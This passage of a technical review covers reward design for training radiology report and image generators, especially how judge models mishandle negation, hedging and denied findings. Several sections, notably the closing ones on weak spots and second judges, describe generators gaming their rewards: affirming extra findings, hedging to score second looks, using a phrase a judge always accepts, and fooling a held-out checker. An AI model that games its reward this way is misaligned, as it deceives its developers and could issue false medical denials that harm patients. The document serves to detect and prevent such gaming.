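When F1 was the only reward, the generator became much better at naming findings, but its BLEU-4 score fell by half. Radiologists' reports contain many stock statements that a finding is absent, so the score could have fallen because the generator stopped writing these statements or because it worded them differently. The recovery after BLEU-2 was added fits both explanations. Distinguishing them would require counting these statements in the reports from each stage.

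Recall rose far more than precision, which suggests that the generator began to affirm many more findings. Dividing recall by precision gives a rough estimate of how many findings it affirmed for each one in the reference, which rose from about 0.9 before training to about 1.3 afterwards. The reward encourages this because adding a finding raises expected F1 whenever its probability of being correct exceeds half the current F1, or about 26% here. A generator that gives pneumonia a 30% probability therefore scores higher on average by reporting it than by leaving it out.

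This reward must count "possible pneumonia" as either present or absent, so it gives no separate credit for hedging. The generator could therefore stop hedging even if CheXbert labeled every sentence correctly.

Two further choices by Lu and colleagues favor affirmed findings. Their method gives extra weight in training to the words that matter most for the diagnosis. One version gives more weight to words that are rare among the eight reports in a group, and Lu and colleagues list "no acute" among the boilerplate that this version should play down. The version they chose gives more weight to words that strongly affect CheXbert's output for diseases that the reference affirms. A denial of any other disease therefore gets little extra weight, although "no" is the most important word in it.

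They also chose training X-rays for which the generator's reports disagreed about the findings. This reduced the share of groups in which every report earned the same reward from 35.5% to 16.9%. But they measured disagreement by whether CheXbert marked a finding as present. If one report denied a pneumothorax and another didn't mention it, the two counted as agreeing, so the selection didn't help the generator learn when a denial is needed.

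### A reward for looking again

Chen and colleagues built their generator, UR2-MLLM, to use doubt as a signal to look at the X-ray again. They first trained it on phrases containing hedges such as "may" and "likely", with each phrase linked to a region of the X-ray. They then rewrote examples of step-by-step reasoning so that a hedge comes just before the generator marks a region, looks at it again and writes a summary. In the last stage, they used GRPO to reward these second looks.

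The contrastive model BioMedCLIP supplies the reward. It compares the marked region with the summary, and the method subtracts the average similarity for random regions of the same size:

reward = s(marked region, summary) − average of s(random region, summary).

The generator gets the average of these differences if it takes several second looks, and 0 if it takes none. Subtracting the scores for random regions makes sense because any part of a chest X-ray will somewhat resemble a sentence about chests.

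The formula encourages the generator to look again, and to choose easy regions when it does, whether or not its doubt is justified. If the regions it marks usually match better than random ones, it gets a higher reward for looking again, and it has been trained to hedge before each look. But because the reward is an average, many second looks don't raise the reward above that for one good one. The generator therefore does best by expressing doubt about whichever region BioMedCLIP can match most easily and confidence about everything else. Rewards for accuracy, coherence and format limit how far it can do this.

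The reward could also carry BioMedCLIP's trouble with negation into the reports. If the generator re-examines the bottom of the left lung, where there is an effusion, the summaries "effusion" and "no effusion" may score almost the same, since BioMedCLIP did poorly on NegBench's question about "does not show Lung Opacity". The accuracy reward would then have to correct the false denial.

UR2-MLLM outperformed the closest earlier model on all five clinical measures that Chen and colleagues report for MIMIC, including RadGraph F1, where it scored 21.47. These measures do not show the effect on hedging, because overall accuracy can improve while hedges become less informative. A direct check would compare how often the generator hedged each finding, before and after GRPO, with how often the finding was present.

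## Testing a judge and designing a reward that reads polarity

A developer can measure how a judge handles denials before training a generator on its scores. The test requires pairs of texts that differ only in polarity, pairs of images that differ only in the finding, and a separate result for each combination of text and image.

### Building the pairs

The texts for pleural effusion could look like this. They cover the four states of a finding and include some wordings that clinical text-mining software got wrong.

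| State | Text | Score on an X-ray with an effusion | Score on an X-ray without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | "Pleural effusion" | High | Low |
| Affirmed, with a pseudo-negation | "No change in pleural effusion" | High | Low |
| Denied | "No pleural effusion" | Low | High |
| Denied, without a negation word | "The pleural spaces are clear" | Low | High |
| Hedged | "Pleural effusion cannot be excluded" | In between | In between |
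| Unmentioned | No sentence about effusion | In between | In between |

A single X-ray can't show whether an effusion has changed, so only its presence counts in the second row. To check whether a judge rewards justified hedges, the test needs X-rays on which a panel of radiologists disagree, because clear-cut X-rays don't justify hedging.

The test sentences should appear in full-length reports, because GREEN nearly always detected a reversed sentence presented alone but often missed one in a full report.

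Images are harder to match than sentences because two patients differ in much more than one finding. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) uses matched images from which the lesion has been erased. Erasing can leave traces that a model might detect, so a test should also include unedited X-rays. The paper's evaluation includes one such set, with 300 X-rays that show a pneumothorax and 300 that don't.

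Tests of a judge should report results for each finding separately. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two models that did not report a pneumothorax in any of 432 X-rays that showed one. As judges, they would probably accept every denial of a pneumothorax, true or false.

Existing test sets need some repair before they can serve this purpose. *NAST* (2026) builds pairs of chest X-ray questions that differ only in polarity, but it discards X-rays labeled "No Finding", which are the ones that get stock normal reports. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) draws 50 X-rays with each finding and 50 without, adding X-rays labeled as uncertain when there were too few without. A judge that rejects a denial of the finding on one of those uncertain X-rays may well be right. The paper also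 reports that 476 of 1,398 items meant to contain a false denial had no sentence with the error.

For an image generator, the texts would be "a desk with a lamp" and "a desk without a lamp", each scored against two pictures that differ only in whether the lamp is present. "A bare desk" excludes the lamp without a negation word, and "a desk with nothing on it but a lamp" includes one despite the word "nothing". For a metric that compares reports, two reference reports replace the two images.

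### A judge that looks accurate

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true denials and 85% of false ones. Most denials in chest X-ray reports are true, so a test might contain 940 true denials and 60 false ones. The judge is right about 846 of the true ones and 9 of the false ones, for an accuracy of 85.5%.

That accuracy is misleading, because a judge that accepted every denial would score 94%. This judge's acceptance raises the probability that a denial is true only from 94.0% to 94.3%. With equal numbers of true and false denials, its accuracy would be 52.5%.

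The Youden index is 5 points regardless of the mix of true and false denials. Developers should also report the two acceptance rates, because a judge that accepts 20% of true denials and 15% of false ones has the same index but leaves most correct outputs unrewarded.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what such an index means for GRPO. On average, the advantage of correct outputs exceeds that of wrong ones by

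J / σ,

where J is the Youden index as a fraction and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the pictures for the desk prompt contain a lamp, this judge accepts 87.5% of all the pictures, so σ is 0.33 and the gap is 0.15. A perfect judge would give a gap of 2, about 13 times as large.

In their idealized model, the generator eventually learns the correct behavior as long as J is positive, but real training runs end sooner. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, lists results from Rad and colleagues' experiments with programming tasks. With J at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when false rejections dominated and 14.6 when false acceptances did, compared with 20.8 when the rewards were error-free.

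An index of 5 points is also hard to distinguish from zero. With 50 true and 50 false denials, the 95% interval is about 13 points either way, and excluding zero takes about 340 of each.

For report generators, even a positive index for denials isn't enough. GRPO compares several reports on the same X-ray, so a false denial competes with a true affirmation, not with a true denial of someone else's effusion. Suppose the same judge has these acceptance rates:

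| Report | X-ray with an effusion | X-ray without one |
|---|---|---|
| "Pleural effusion" | 80% | 20% |
| "No pleural effusion" | 85% | 90% |

The judge accepts each sentence more often when it is true. But on X-rays with an effusion, it accepts the false denial more often than the true affirmation, so training would teach the generator to deny effusions that are there. A developer has to compare the numbers within each column to see this.

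### Positive questions, with the "not" in code

The simplest fix is to ask the judge only positive questions and have software apply any negation. This avoids the drop in kappa, of up to 18.8 points, that occurred when judges were asked negated questions.

Gautam and colleagues do this with the three vision models in T2I-NSI, even for awkward wordings. For "unlit lamp", the models rate how well the picture shows a "lit lamp". For "no flowers are not vibrant", they check "all flowers are vibrant".

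The reward also has to prevent the generator from satisfying the prompt with an empty room. Sammani and colleagues first ask whether the scene is right, and ask about the forbidden object only if the answer is "yes", so a picture has to pass both checks.

With this design, the software that splits the prompt has to determine what the negation covers, instead of the judge. Pokhrel and colleagues' text model often failed to mark the exact denied phrase. Gautam and colleagues did better by generating the positive and negated prompts together. In an audit, only 5 of 300 pairs needed a minor correction.

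Developers of image generators can have people check the splits, because the training prompts are fixed in advance. A report generator writes new sentences at every step of training, so nobody can check them all, and it may learn wordings that the software misreads.

Positive questions don't guarantee correct answers either. In the T2I-NSI human study of pictures for negated prompts, people rated the forbidden things as more visible (0.78) than the vision models did (0.62). A reward with a badly chosen threshold would accept some of those pictures.

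### Detectors

Detectors can check a picture without asking a model questions about it. Elfatairy and colleagues first use one to locate every named object. A second model then compares each cropped object with a list of colors or materials, and geometric rules check positions. A negated color passes only if its score is clearly below that of the best match, so a near tie counts as a violation.

The acceptance rates below follow from the error counts on their 600 labeled images. The two question-answering judges received separate, positively worded questions.

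| Evaluator | Correct images accepted | Wrong images accepted | GPU memory | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors and rules | 85.0% | 11.7% | 6.3 GiB | 0.78 s |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.2% | 9.1% | 16.8 GiB | 0.49 s |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.0% | 8.1% | 62.8 GiB | 0.99 s |

The detectors nearly match the largest judge, with an index of 73 points compared with 74, and need a tenth of the memory. But they would be slower than the small judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, taking about 19 seconds rather than 12 to score a group of 24 pictures one at a time.

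Detectors are limited mainly by their vocabulary. The benchmark covers 79 kinds of object, which don't include desks or lamps. Some detectors, including the one in T2I-NSI, accept any phrase. But the T2I-NSI detector's average rating differed by at most 0.011 between pictures for positive and negated prompts, compared with 0.09 to 0.16 for the question-answering model.

Rules can also pass a picture for lack of evidence. In NegT2IBench, 19.0% of the negated relations that passed did so only because the geometry was ambiguous, rising to 55.5% for "in front of" and "behind". Two objects side by side satisfy "not behind", but a generator rewarded for this may learn only to line objects up.

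### A status for every finding

A report generator could write its prose and also fill in a form that marks each finding as present, absent, uncertain or not assessed. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that medical vision-language models need training that encodes presence, absence and uncertainty explicitly. With a form, the reward can compare entries without interpreting "no" in the prose.

The developer can then set the penalty for each error. Suppose a correct entry earns 1 point, a false "present" loses 1, a false "absent" loses 3, and "uncertain" earns 0. If the probability of an effusion is p, "present" earns 2p − 1 points on average and "absent" earns 1 − 4p. The generator's best choice is therefore "absent" when p is below 25%, "present" when it is above 50%, and "uncertain" in between. If the developer wants to distinguish a 30% chance from a 45% one, the field can hold a probability, and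 a Brier score can reward the generator for reporting its actual estimate.

"Not assessed" is for findings that the X-ray can't settle, such as the size of a heart that is partly outside the frame. A generator could also use it to avoid difficult findings. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* has a sensible scoring rule for a similar option, referring the case. Referral counts as correct on X-rays without a pneumothorax, but only "present" counts as correct on X-rays with one, so a model that refers every case has a Youden index of zero.

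The labels needed to score the form are much harder to obtain than the form itself. Labels extracted from reports are blank for unmentioned findings, so either radiologists would have to review the X-rays or the reward would have to skip those findings. The doctor also reads the prose, which may contradict the form unless software writes the sentences from the form's entries.

A form can also record where the generator looked. Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, require the generator to draw a box around each region of the chest and describe that region. The description earns a reward only if the box overlaps the correct region well enough. They want to discourage stock phrases such as "no pneumothorax" that the generator writes without checking the image.

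In a smaller experiment, rewarding both the boxes and the descriptions gave a RadGraph F1 of 23.73, compared with 21.18 for rewarding neither. Rewarding only the descriptions gave 20.27, which is worse than no reward. When only the boxes were rewarded, the model found the right regions but gave the same findings for several of them. Musinguzi and colleagues report identical scores for the descriptions-only run and for a run with an overlap threshold of zero, so it isn't clear which reward produced the 20.27. Their method also needs annotated regions, which they say exist only for chest X-rays. A correct box also doesn't prove that the generator examined what was inside it.

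### Matching findings as sets

*SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde et al., 2026) treats a report as a set of sentences, because the order of findings rarely matters. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and the distance between two sentences is (1 − the cosine similarity of their vectors)/2. To compare two reports, *SDR* matches every sentence in each report to the nearest sentence in the other. The Chamfer distance averages the resulting distances within each report and then across the two, while the Hausdorff distance takes the largest one. The reward is 1 minus the distance between the reports.

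On MIMIC, GRPO with the Hausdorff reward raised the average CheXbert F1 of three models from 0.495 to 0.515. On another collection, the Chamfer reward raised one model's CheXbert F1 from 0.705 to 0.734 but lowered its RadGraph F1 from 0.247 to 0.224.

Gulluk and colleagues suggest that the Hausdorff reward penalizes contradictions. That depends on whether the language model, a general-purpose one they did not retrain, embeds contradictory sentences far apart. Suppose "No pleural effusion" has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "Pleural effusion" and 0.6 with the next most similar sentence, "No pneumothorax". The reference has five sentences, including the denial, and the generated report matches the other four exactly.

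| Generated report | Chamfer distance | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Denial reversed | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Denial omitted | 0.02 | 0.20 |

With these invented but plausible cosines, one measure penalizes reversing the denial no more than omitting it, and the other penalizes reversing it half as much. Adding a status to each sentence would fix this, since software could then set the distance between opposite statuses to 1. Sentences such as "No effusion or pneumothorax" would first have to be split into separate findings.

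### Weighting precision against recall

A screening program may prefer false alarms to missed disease, while a doctor confirming a diagnosis may prefer the opposite. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, reward

λ · precision + (1 − λ) · recall,

along with a small reward for wording. They vary λ at random during training and give its value to the generator, so that a hospital can choose the balance later without retraining. A higher λ raised precision and lowered recall. F1 was highest at 0.3, with a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.656.

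This reward counts uncertain findings as present and, like others based on positive labels, doesn't distinguish denied findings from unmentioned ones. If each finding were labeled with a status, developers could weight denials separately. The precision of denials would be the share that are true, and their recall would be the share of absent findings that the report denies. Both should be high for a pneumothorax after a catheter placement, but a false denial is worse than an omitted one.

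### When the generator learns the weak spots

A judge can pass the test on average and still have a weakness that a generator can learn to exploit. Suppose the test uses 20 wordings of a denial, and the judge is perfect on 19 but always accepts "unremarkable for pneumothorax". Its index is 95 points, yet a generator that learns to use that phrase can deny any pneumothorax and still get the reward. Developers should report results for each wording.

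*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately created such weaknesses in text tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% with correct rewards. When the checker accepted such answers only half the time, the model didn't exploit the weakness, and training was only slightly slower.

Results from before training also go out of date, because the generator's outputs change. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. Retraining a judge on known tricks helps for a while, but in one study they review, a new search still found phrases that made retrained judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training.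 For a fair comparison, the developer should also keep some wordings out of any retraining.

### A second judge that never gave the reward

The judge's average score rises during training whether the outputs improve or the generator exploits the judge's mistakes, so the score alone can't show which has happened. A second judge not used in training can help if it makes different mistakes. If the first judge's score rises and the second's doesn't, the generator has probably learned to exploit the first.

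Judges share more mistakes than one might expect. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine language models judging text, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51.

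Judges from the same family tend to make even more similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. By the formula, the two Qwen judges are worth about 1.45 independent judges and two different models about 1.6, so choosing a judge from another family helps only a little.

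The second judge should probably work differently from the first. PickScore is a poor check on CLIP because it is a retrained CLIP, and a detector would be a better check on either. If the generator was trained on a metric that compares reports, the second judge should use the X-ray. Both judges should receive the outputs in the same format, because the checkers in Vosoughi and colleagues' study responded differently to how a checklist recorded missing findings.

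Developers also shouldn't use the second judge to choose among versions of the generator, since that would favor versions that benefit from its mistakes too. A judge used for neither training nor selection can still fail. Gupta and Joshi describe a generator trained on one judge's scores whose answers also fooled the stronger judge meant to check them. People therefore need to label a sample of the outputs, including some on which the two judges agree.
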